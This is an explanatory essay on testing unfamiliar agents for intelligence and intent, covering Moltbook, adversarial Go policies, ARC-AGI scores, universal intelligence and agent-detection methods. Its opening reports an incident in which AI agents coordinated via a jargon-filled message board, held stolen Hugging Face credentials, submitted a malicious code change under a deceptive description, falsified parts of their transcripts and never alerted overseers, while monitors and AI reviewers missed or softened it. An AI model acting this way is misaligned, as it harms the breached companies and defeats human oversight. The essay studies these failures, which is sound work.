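On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's systems started another investigation. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while dealing with its break-in, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

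Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised the report as showing that OpenAI had missed warning signs and failed to act on them. The failure to act seems to have been more serious. People detected the messages in May and again in June, and the words were not hard to decode, but they did not work out what the agents were using the board for or how far this could go. The second Axios article reported that investigators found only a handful of agents that considered alerting OpenAI, and none that did.

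Afterwards, OpenAI ran the automatic review system from its commercial products on some of the agents' records, and the system flagged many of the dangerous actions. This is further evidence that the messages and actions were not too alien to recognise. It is weaker evidence that the system would have prevented the attack. OpenAI already knew these records were bad, so the test doesn't show how often the system would flag harmless work, and people may stop paying attention to a monitor that raises many false alarms.

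### Too much to read

Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what had happened. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's reasoning and actions, and many were several million tokens (words or pieces of words) long. Even at a million tokens each, or about 750,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would have needed more than 30 working years to read them all.

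The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which had taken part in the attack. METR describes several of their mistakes. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

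More subtly, the AI readers tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under an innocent description. The AI reader's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI reader to check, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, since the other agents on the board had approved it. METR found no case of a reader lying, but was not confident it would have noticed one.

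These weaknesses could cause either kind of error. METR warns that the summaries may have made the agents seem less deceptive than they were, or their coordination more impressive. Agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The examples METR found were small, obvious tests, but more skilful falsification would have been harder to spot.

The jargon added to the workload because investigators often had to read much of what surrounded a message to interpret it. They at first took "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' projects and found out only on their third visit that it was part of an agent's name. They were also unsure what some passages of the agents' reasoning meant. METR still thinks a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the AI readers' errors.

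Hugging Face had faced the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Its AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion, and AI agents then analysed a log of more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days. The company first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. It switched to an open model it could run itself.

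### Moltbook

Six months earlier, the public had followed a very different message board called Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Within days, agents there seemed to have founded a religion called Crustafarianism, declared humanity obsolete and begun to invent a private language. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called it "one of the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent things" he had seen.

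Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to find out which Moltbook posts had people behind them. Security researchers had already found that about 17,000 human accounts ran the site's supposed 1.5 million agents, and journalists had found that anyone could post as any agent.

Li's method relies on timing. The software that ran the agents was designed to wake each one at intervals of four hours or more, to read the site and decide whether to post. An agent left to itself should therefore post fairly regularly, whereas a person can tell an agent to post at any moment. Li measured irregularity by the coefficient of variation,

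CoV = s / m,

where m is the average time between an agent's posts and s is the standard deviation of those times. Suppose one agent posts at intervals of 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours, and another at intervals of 0.1, 0.2, 9, 0.1 and 10.6 hours. Both average four hours, but the first has a CoV of 0.16 and the second has a CoV of 1.2.

Li counted agents scoring below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% counted as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced. Li then looked for the first agent to post about each of six popular themes. After a security breach closed the site for a few days, people had to log their agents in again, so Li also compared how common each theme was before and after the closure.

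| Theme | Timing of the first agent to post | Fall after the closure | Li's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-driven |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human-driven |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-driven |
| Hostility to humans | In between | 7.2-fold | Human-driven |
| "My human" | Unclassified | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the site's own instructions |
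| Secret language | Unclassified | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

None of the six themes began with a clearly autonomous agent. That is useful evidence against the most sensational reports, but the method has serious weaknesses. Li had no posts of known origin to check the labels against, so their error rate is unknown. The method also leaves out the 82% of agents that had posted fewer than five times.

Irregular timing can arise without any human intervention. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability p each time. Its CoV is then √(1 − p). If it posts half the time, its CoV is 0.71. The method will count it as autonomous only if it posts more than three quarters of the time. A single interruption can have an even larger effect. An agent that posts every four hours, except for one two-day gap among 21 intervals, has a CoV of about 1.5, so the method would count it as human-influenced.

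Regular timing is ambiguous too. The agents Li calls autonomous typically posted about 11 times a day, but an agent that wakes every four hours has only six chances to post. Many may have been following some other timer, perhaps in a script someone wrote to send out advertisements. The timing of posts had no significant relation to promotional language or other signs of human involvement in them. Li takes this to mean that timing and content measure different things, but it also means that the content does not corroborate the timing.

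Li relies mainly on the closure for support, but the paper's account of it is inconsistent. Li reports in one passage that human-influenced agents came back first, making up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours, and in another that autonomous agents resumed before people returned. Li also gives the length of the closure as 44 hours, but the dates and times in the paper are about 68 hours apart. The falls in the table don't distinguish the themes well either. Li attributes "my human" to the site's instructions, yet it fell further than consciousness or Crustafarianism. Any fad might also fade in a few days.

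The security findings are therefore stronger evidence than the timing, because they show that any post on Moltbook could have come from a person. This undermines the claim that the agents had started a religion on their own, but it doesn't prove that people wrote the posts. A person may have typed a single line of instruction and left the rest to the model. Li found out least about the secret language; the posts Li traced mentioned one, but they are no more evidence that anybody used it than the headlines about Facebook's bots were.

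### Superhuman programs with a blind spot

A false alarm can also involve a system with real abilities. After AlphaGo, Go programs became so strong that no person could expect to beat them in an ordinary game. The false alarm was the natural assumption that such a program understood the basics at least as well as a good amateur.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, the leading open Go program. KataGo did not change during this training, so the opponent could learn its particular weaknesses. In the later version of the paper, the opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, yet human amateurs could easily beat it.

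The most successful trick was to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then slowly surround the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, learned the trick and, without a computer's help during play, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program. The trick also worked against other superhuman programs.

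The mistake was to infer too much from an average. Let W(o) be a program's win rate against an opponent o. Its rating reflects the average

E[W(o)]

over the opponents that it normally meets. Whether it has a blind spot that someone can exploit depends on the minimum,

min W(o),

over all possible opponents. An average near 1 is compatible with a minimum near 0, as long as the dangerous opponents almost never turn up. Earlier programs and human professionals had no reason to build games around surrounding a ring, so millions of ordinary games revealed little about how KataGo would cope.

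KataGo still beats professionals who play normally. Observers had seen a real ability and misdescribed it, like the people who credited Clever Hans with arithmetic. People have blind spots too, such as optical illusions, but a player who loses a ring of stones to a trick will probably watch for it in the next game, while KataGo kept losing to it until its developers changed its training.

In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng and colleagues (2024) tested three defences against the trick. They trained one program on positions that illustrated it, trained another through repeated rounds against new attackers, and built a third on a different kind of network. Some of the defences worked against known attacks, but none withstood newly trained opponents. Most of the effective new attacks were variations on the ring. So the programs had learned to avoid particular examples of the trick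 without learning the general idea, which a person can explain in a sentence.

### Comparing the causes

| Case | What observers went by | What they had not checked |
|---|---|---|
| School maths | Answers to bare questions | Answers with written working |
| GPT-6 Astra's safety research | Results under one description of the work | Results on matched tasks under another |
| Move 37 | How strong people play | How the game would develop |
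| Physics tests | The answer key and the grader | Whether these were right |
| OpenAI's message board | Separate alerts | What the messages amounted to together |
| Moltbook | What the posts said | Who had prompted them |
| Go programs | Results against ordinary opponents | Opponents that search for a weakness |

In most of these cases, someone could expose the error by changing one condition, such as the wording of a question or the choice of opponent. The case of OpenAI's message board required no experiment, but several people held parts of the evidence, and they or their managers had to put the parts together and decide that the evidence was important.

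Moltbook drew attention because its agents wrote about secret languages and machine religion, but they hardly talked to each other. Li found that 93.8% of the comments in the sample replied directly to a post instead of to another comment, and that when one agent commented on another's post, the other reciprocated only about 1% of the time. The agents on OpenAI's board coordinated a great deal, answering each other's questions and dividing up the work, but their posts looked like technical clutter because they were written in abbreviated English about bugs and deadlines.

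These cases may make such evidence seem more readable than it is, because we know only about the misses that someone later discovered, and a private code that people could not read would probably be harder to discover. But OpenAI's main alerts did not depend on anyone reading what the agents wrote. The alert on 27 June came from unusual network activity, the failure in early July from sheer volume, and the alert on 19 July from unusual requests to OpenAI's systems. The same alerts could have gone off if the agents had written in a code that nobody understood, though the responders would have found it much harder to work out what the board was for.

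## Which tests of intelligence work without reading the agent's mind?

Several tests of intelligence depend only on what an agent does or produces, so they work even when nobody can interpret its representations. Passing one can be strong evidence that an agent is intelligent, but failing is much weaker evidence that it isn't, because each test relies on assumptions about what the agent can perceive, what it will work for and how long it needs.

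### Performance across all environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They wanted a definition that could apply equally to a fly, a person and a chess program, so it ignores how the agent works. An environment is anything that takes in an agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, such as a maze or a game of chess. The intelligence of an agent π is

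Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the total reward that the agent gets on average in that environment, on a scale where it can't exceed 1. K is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because they consider preferring simple explanations part of intelligence. Most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and then gives 58. With this weighting, an agent does better on average by guessing 10.

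The definition gives sensible results in easy cases. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, because chess has only a small weight and the machine can do nothing else. A crude program that keeps a table of which action has produced the most reward after each observation would score higher. Legg and Hutter are less sure how people would score. Much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, so a person might not do especially well compared with some learning algorithms.

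A gigantic table of precomputed answers could score very highly without doing what we would normally call thinking. Legg and Hutter reply that they don't care, because the table would still be amazingly good at solving problems. This is a good answer for someone who wants to know what a system can do, but it won't satisfy someone who wants to know whether the system thinks.

An unfamiliar intelligence could fail a reward-based test if it had no interest in the reward. Testers use rewards because they cannot assume that an animal or a machine understands instructions. But such a test does not separate two abilities, working out what the task is and then doing it, and an agent indifferent to the reward may appear to have neither.

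Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. A shorter candidate may always be still running, and no general method can tell whether it will ever finish. Legg and Veness write in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that this makes the definition difficult to turn into a practical test. A tester could generate environments at random and average the agent's results, but would probably miss talents that matter in only a few of them. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports testing decisions in many environments but rejects simplicity as the basis for weighting them.

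### Simple in which language?

The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. Suppose there are only three environments. Agent A gets rewards of 1, 0 and 0 in them, and agent B gets 0, 1 and 1. The table shows their scores under two languages that each make a different environment the simplest to describe.

| | Complexities | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First language | 1, 2, 3 | 1/2 = 0.5 | 1/4 + 1/8 = 0.375 |
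| Second language | 3, 1, 2 | 1/8 = 0.125 | 1/2 + 1/4 = 0.75 |

A is more intelligent in the first language and B in the second, although neither agent has changed. The formal theory uses the language of a "reference machine", an idealised computer that runs the descriptions as programs.

Legg and Hutter knew that changing the machine could change the ranking, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. They had some reason to expect this, because one machine can run another's programs using a translation program, so switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to any description. But each added bit halves an environment's weight, so if the translation program is 20 bits long, the switch can cut the weight to about a millionth of what it was.

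Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the choice of reference machine can almost entirely determine an agent's score. For example, an environment could give an agent the maximum reward forever if its first action is to go left, and nothing if it goes right. Some reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight. On that machine, every agent that starts by going left scores above 0.999 and every agent that starts by going right scores below 0.001, whatever else they can do.

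With a more elaborate version of this trick, any behaviour that a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. AIXI, a theoretical agent with the highest possible score on one machine, can score close to the minimum on another.

Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural, and nobody would use one for a real test, but researchers have no accepted definition of a natural machine. A tester could require a short translation to and from some standard machine, but would then have to choose the standard. People would probably choose one that makes solid objects and small whole numbers simple to describe. An agent that had only ever routed internet traffic might find other things simple, and a test weighted towards what humans find simple would underrate it.

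### Games without instructions

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, rather than by how skilled it already is. A program that plays chess well after a million practice games may still be a slow learner. As *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) explains, Chollet published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, to go with this definition. Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured squares before and after some change, and the test taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules differ between puzzles, so memorising old ones should not help much.

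The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of games. At each step the agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 squares in 16 colours and a list of legal actions, but nobody tells it the rules or the aim. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the score for completing a level as

(h / a)²,

where a is the number of actions the agent took and h is a human baseline. If people need 10 actions and the agent takes 100, it scores 1%. An agent that finished every level of every game at that pace would therefore get 1% overall, and someone who saw only the score might think it had hardly finished anything.

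When the games came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.51%. By November, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 100% on ARC-AGI-3. An earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). Smaller systems have also improved. The winner of this year's ARC-AGI-2 competition, which requires entries to run offline, scored 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for last year's winner (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

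These scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and determines what the model can remember between moves. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. A provider adapter instead preserves the model's reasoning between moves, in a form ARC Prize describes as opaque, and condenses long histories.

| Model | Standard harness | With provider adapter |
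|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The effect was even larger for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 7.8% in July under the official harness of the time, which, as The Decoder explains, discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the gain from keeping the reasoning and summarising old context. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what happened, and use the program to plan. This raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.33% to 95.35% without changing its weights. They reran the games that went badly and kept the better score, which inflates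 the result but probably explains little of the 82-point rise.

ARC Prize defends its standard set-up as the fairest way to compare models from different companies. That seems right for a ranking, but the higher score is better evidence of what a model can do. A person who forgot everything except a few notes after each move would also play a game badly, but that wouldn't show they were unable to learn it. Frieder (2026, *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*) likewise attributes the high scores of a system built on an open model to many complementary choices in design, training and use.

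ARC-AGI requires no language or specialised facts, but it does include assumptions about how people think. Its puzzles rely on "Core Knowledge", such as the idea that the world contains objects, which children typically have before the age of four. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) also lists "easy for humans, hard for AI" as a design guideline. This makes the puzzles good at finding things that people can do and machines cannot. They do not reward abilities that people lack, such as sorting photographs by the kind of patterns, invisible to people, that Ilyas and colleagues studied.

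An unfamiliar intelligence could also fail a test because it doesn't divide a scene into objects, much as gibbons failed when strings lay flat on the floor. Or it might try everything because it is used to situations where actions carry no penalty. That would be scored as a lack of intelligence, though it could be a sensible habit.

Nobody has to understand how an agent plays a game to score it. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra invented its own shorthand to keep track of the games. Its score would have been the same even if nobody could read the shorthand.

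### Finding out what an agent knows from its choices

A good score does not show what the agent has learned about its surroundings. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour might not require an internal picture of the world, because an agent can keep looking at the world itself. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that is good at reaching distant goals must have one, because its choices contain enough information for someone else to reconstruct how its environment works.

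By a world model they mean the probabilities

P(s′ | s, a),

or how likely it is that taking action a in situation s leads to situation s′. They consider agents that accept goals, such as "reach the charger, then the door", and allow goals with up to n steps. The agent need not be perfect. Its chance of achieving each goal must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent, so δ is 0 for a perfect agent and 0.5 for one that may succeed half as often.

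The method works by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose a robot knows how often a sticky door opens when it pushes, and an experimenter wants to find this out from the robot. The experimenter offers a choice between two ways to succeed:

1. Press the red button, then have the door open at most k times in the next 100 pushes.
2. Press the blue button, then have it open more than k times in the next 100 pushes.

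If the door opens with probability 0.7, blue is better for every k up to 69, and red is better from 70. The experimenter repeats the offer with different values of k, sees that an ideal robot switches at 70, and estimates the probability as 70/100. The estimate depends only on which button the robot presses first, so the experimenter doesn't have to look inside the robot or even watch it push the door. Repeating this for every situation and action gives the whole world model.

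For an imperfect agent, the switch may come at slightly the wrong place. Richens and colleagues prove that one can still recover each probability P with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

| True probability | Steps in the goal (n) | Shortfall from the best agent (δ) | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 101 | 0 | 0.065 |
| 0.7 | 101 | 0.5 | 0.092 |
| 0.7 | 10,001 | 0.5 | 0.009 |
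| 0.01 | 101 | 0 | 0.014 |

Even an agent that succeeds only half as often as the best possible agent must have an accurate model if its goals are long enough. In the last row, the possible error is larger than the probability itself, so an agent can do very well at goals of that length without having learned about rare events.

The theorem assumes that the agent sees its whole situation, that there are finitely many situations, that the agent can get from any situation to any other, and that the rules never change. Few real environments meet all these conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their situation.

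The method also seems to work in some cases that the theorem doesn't cover. Richens and colleagues tested it in a random environment with 20 situations and five actions. Their agents failed some goals completely, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

An agent that pursues only immediate results doesn't need a world model. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect choices by such an agent may reveal nothing about the probabilities. For other agents, the theorem shows that their choices contain this information, but not that the agents use it to plan. A huge table of correct choices would contain the same world model, so the objection to Legg and Hutter's definition applies here too.

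The biggest obstacle to using this method on an unfamiliar intelligence is that the agent has to pursue the goals it is given. If the robot pressed buttons for its own reasons, the experimenter might conclude that it knew nothing about doors. Richens and colleagues also point out that the method will underestimate what an agent knows if the agent plans badly.

The experimenter also has to list the possible situations in advance. If the agent distinguishes between situations that the experimenter treats as the same, the recovered model will omit those distinctions. The experimenter can therefore use the method to learn what an alien mind knows about our categories, but not to discover that it has others.

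### Proofs that a computer can check

An agent that does badly at our games might still produce something that people can check. It is hard to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 works without knowing how someone found it. Mathematical proofs can also be checked this way. A proof-checking program accepts each line of a formal proof only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so the check is the same whether the proof came from a mathematician or a machine that nobody understands.

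On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof, found by its AI system, that quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The pure form of this theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together. Physicists had used the theory for decades without such a proof. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*).

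Even if a computer had already checked the proof, the committee would still be needed, because a checker can only confirm that the conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions in the file. It can't confirm that these mean what people think they mean. For example, suppose a programmer asks for a proof that a sorting program always returns a list in the right order, but forgets to say that the output must contain the same items as the input. A checker would then accept a proof for a program that always returns an empty list. With Yang–Mills theory, experts have to judge whether the formal definitions describe the theory that physicists use.

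People also had to decide how much the result achieved. It solves half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. The other half, still open in late November, is to prove that there is a "mass gap", meaning that the lightest particle in the theory has a mass above zero.

The committee also said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work the proof relies on. This matters for judging how much intelligence the proof shows, because completing a nearly finished argument takes less independent ability than starting from nothing. A checker would accept either proof, so telling them apart would require experts who know the earlier work.

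Even so, this may be the best of these tests for avoiding false alarms. A valid proof of a hard and correctly stated theorem is very unlikely to be luck, and checking it does not require an expert's answer key, which can be wrong, as the physics tests showed. The process that produced the proof may still not count as intelligent. Natural selection, for example, planned nothing but produced the eye, which anyone can confirm works. The lack of planning may not matter if intelligence is defined by results.

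The test will miss a lot, however, because it works only for problems that someone has stated formally, and only if the agent writes its answers in a language the checker can read. Good judgement about people, for example, would produce no proof to check. Faisal reports that ARC Prize's organisers make a similar distinction. They say AI can work exhaustively through open problems once these are stated formally, and they plan to aim ARC-AGI-4, due in early 2027, at tasks that require new ideas.

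### Competence in unexpected places

Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, looks for problem-solving in systems that most people wouldn't think to test, such as tissues and very simple programs. He disturbs a system and sees whether it reaches its usual outcome by another route. For example, Vandenberg, Adams and Levin (2012) found that tadpoles with eyes, jaws and other facial parts in the wrong places often developed much more normal faces, because the parts moved along unusual paths. The subject of such a test doesn't need to understand instructions or care about a reward.

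In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) applied it to short programs that sort lists of numbers. Normally one central program moves the numbers. The researchers instead gave each number its own simple rule, such as swapping places with a neighbour that is out of order. They also made some numbers faulty, so that those numbers did not follow their rule.

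These self-sorting lists coped with faults more reliably than the conventional programs. They sometimes became less sorted temporarily while getting round a faulty number, which the researchers compare to delaying gratification. When some numbers in a list followed one rule and the rest followed another, those with the same rule tended to cluster together during the sorting, although neither rule depended on which rule a neighbour followed.

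Zhang and colleagues see these as basic forms of problem-solving that nobody programmed. A sceptic can object that a generous enough observer will find problem-solving anywhere, even in water that goes round a rock as it flows downhill, or a marble that ends up at the bottom of a bowl wherever it is released.

The choice of measure can also create an apparent detour. In the list 2, 4, 1, 3, two of the three neighbouring pairs are in the right order (2, 4 and 1, 3). An ordinary sorting program may then swap the 4 and the 1, which gives 2, 1, 4, 3. Now only one neighbouring pair (1, 4) is in the right order, so the list looks less sorted. But if we count all the pairs in the wrong order, including those that aren't neighbours, the same swap reduces the number from three to two. By that measure the list is closer to being sorted, and the swap didn't delay the sorting.

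The clustering might also have a mundane explanation. Marathon runners of similar speed end up near each other without trying to, and numbers that follow the same rule might cluster because they move at similar speeds. Zhang and colleagues have a better argument about the detours. Under some rules, detours became more common when more numbers were faulty, which suggests that they were partly a response to obstacles and not just a product of how they were measured.

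Levin thinks we should credit a system with as much competence as helps us predict and control it, and no more. Saying that a thermostat is trying to keep a room at 20 degrees helps, because we can then predict that the heating will come on when someone opens a window. Saying that a stone is trying to lie still doesn't help us predict anything that we couldn't predict from physics. The sorting study is good evidence that people can overlook things in code they have used for decades. By Levin's standard, it is weaker evidence of intelligence, because we can already predict every move from the rules and it isn't clear what the psychological description adds.

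This test could still miss an unfamiliar intelligence, because the observer has to know which outcome to watch for. Biologists could tell that the tadpoles' faces were returning to normal because they knew what a frog looks like. If a system kept returning to a state that meant nothing to us, we would probably record it as noise.

### Who chooses the test?

All these methods require someone to choose the tasks, the interface through which the agent acts, and the timescale. The ARC-AGI-3 results show how much the interface can matter. In an example from Legg and Hutter, the timescale determines which of two agents scores higher. One agent quickly finds a way to get a reward of 0.9 in every round. The other spends 80 rounds exploring, with an average reward of 0.2, and then gets 1.0 in every round.

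| Rounds | First agent's total | Second agent's total |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 36 |
| 640 | 576 | 576 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 936 |

A tester who stops before round 640 will rank the first agent higher, but the ranking reverses if the test continues past that round. Legg and Hutter avoid setting a single timescale in their definition by limiting the total reward in each environment. But then how much an agent gains from patience depends on when each environment gives its rewards, so the choice of environments matters even more.

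Varying the tasks, interface and timescale as widely as possible is a better test than letting the agent choose its own tasks, because an agent that could only do arithmetic would choose arithmetic. An agent's ability in some area is at least as great as its best reliable result there, so reliable success in one set-up can reveal an ability that did not show in a hundred others. Failures make an ability less likely, especially if the set-ups were varied and people had good reason to expect them to work, but no finite number of failures can rule it out.

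Trying many set-ups also produces false alarms. Suppose a tester tries 1,000 set-ups on an agent that acts at random, and each has a 1% chance of producing an impressive result by luck. About ten will look like successes, and a tester who reports only those ten will seem to have found hidden intelligence. The tester should keep those ten set-ups unchanged and repeat them with new tasks. A real ability should show up again, as when the elephant Kandula went on using his cube the next day. If none of the ten results recurs, the agent may still be intelligent, but the tester has found no evidence of it.

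## Which tests of intent work without reading the agent's mind?

Observers can often find out what an agent is aiming at by changing its situation and watching how it responds, even if they cannot read its representations. Finding out why it acts that way is harder, because the same behaviour can come from different combinations of goals, beliefs and mistakes. Anthropic ran into this problem in 2026, when it withdrew a public claim about what its models had believed.

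### Does a goal predict the behaviour?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a practical test for whether a system has goals. We can treat it as a rational agent that acts on its beliefs and desires if doing so helps us predict what it will do. He called this taking the intentional stance. Levin applies much the same standard to tissues and sorting programs. The stance works well for AlphaGo, because its moves make sense as attempts to win even though its weights mean nothing to a human reader. It adds nothing for a thrown stone, because we can already predict the stone's path from physics.

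Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this idea into a calculation. They compare two explanations of a system's moves. Under the first it is an agent pursuing one of several goals, and under the second it is a device that reacts to its input in a fixed way. If both are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | moves) = P(moves | agent) / [P(moves | agent) + P(moves | device)].

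Suppose a robot makes ten moves, each with a probability of 0.9 if the robot is heading for its charger and 0.5 if it is following some fixed rule. The evidence favours the goal by (0.9/0.5)¹⁰, or about 357 to 1, so if the two explanations were equally plausible to begin with, the probability that the robot is an agent is 99.7%. Then someone notices a lamp on the charger and suggests another fixed rule, "turn towards the brightest light", which gives each move a probability of 0.95. If this rule was as plausible as the goal to begin with, the evidence favours the rule over the goal by (0.95/0.9)¹⁰, or about 1.7 to 1. The ratio of 357 to 1 compared the goal only with the one alternative anybody had considered.

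Orseau and colleagues tried their method on a triangle that moved around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The possible goals were the four balloons. The possible devices chose each move from the previous move and whatever was directly in front. These odds follow from the published results:

| What the triangle did | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
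| Turned whenever it met a wall | Device | At least 30 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The clumsy route to the blue balloon gives stronger evidence of a goal than the direct route to the magenta one, because the blue balloon was hard to reach and the longer journey contained more moves that a simple reaction would not explain. The method can only compare explanations, so it had to favour one for the random moves in the last row, even though neither fitted them well.

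The result also depends on what the observer counts as a goal. In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned round and went to another. It looked like an agent only if Orseau and colleagues allowed for agents that change their minds. If a triangle ran in circles because it was guarding the middle of the grid, this version of the test would classify it as a device, because guarding was not on the list of goals. An unfamiliar agent could easily have goals that nobody would think to include.

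### What if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world in a different way. Testing for this means asking what a system would do if things were different. If we looked only at what it actually does, we could mistake a rock for an agent, since a rock of exactly the right size can block a pipe as well as a plug designed by an engineer. The rock doesn't meet the paper's definition because it would not change its shape if the pipe were wider.

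In one of their examples, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and can run left or right. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. The floor is icy, so 25% of the time the mouse slips and ends up on the side it didn't choose. If it runs right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%. An experimenter can then change where the cheese usually is, or how often the mouse slips.

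| Situation | Chance of cheese if the mouse chooses right | If it chooses left |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese usually on the right, mouse slips 25% of the time | 70% | 30% |
| Cheese usually on the left, mouse slips 25% of the time | 30% | 70% |
| Cheese usually on the right, mouse slips 75% of the time | 30% | 70% |

A mouse that always runs right out of habit does well in the first situation, but a mouse that is after the cheese should learn to choose left in the other two. The third situation is more revealing because the cheese hasn't moved. A mouse that simply ran towards the smell would keep choosing right, while one that cared where it ended up would learn to aim left, away from the cheese.

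A thermostat fails this test. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, making the room colder. But if the designers had known about the rewiring, they would have built the thermostat differently. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that the thermostat and its designers together are an agent, but the thermostat alone is not. They say the same about most networks trained by reinforcement learning, which stop adapting once training ends. A language model's weights are also fixed while people use it, but the model can respond to new information about its situation, so finding out how far a particular model adapts requires testing it.

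The elephant Kandula passed a version of this test when the researchers took away his cube and he used a tractor tyre instead. Failing the test is less informative, because a mouse that has not yet discovered the change in the ice will keep running right even if it badly wants the cheese. An experimenter can tell a person about a change, but may not know how to tell an unfamiliar agent, or whether it has understood.

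### How strongly does an agent pursue a goal?

Goal-directedness is how far a system's behaviour is explained by its pursuit of an outcome rather than by fixed reactions. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure it by how much better than chance a given goal predicts the system's choices. For a single choice d among n options in situation s, the score is

max E[log q(d | s) − log(1/n)].

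Each q models something that pursues the goal with a certain level of skill and is otherwise as random as possible. The maximum is at the level of skill that fits best, so a clumsy agent can still get a positive score.

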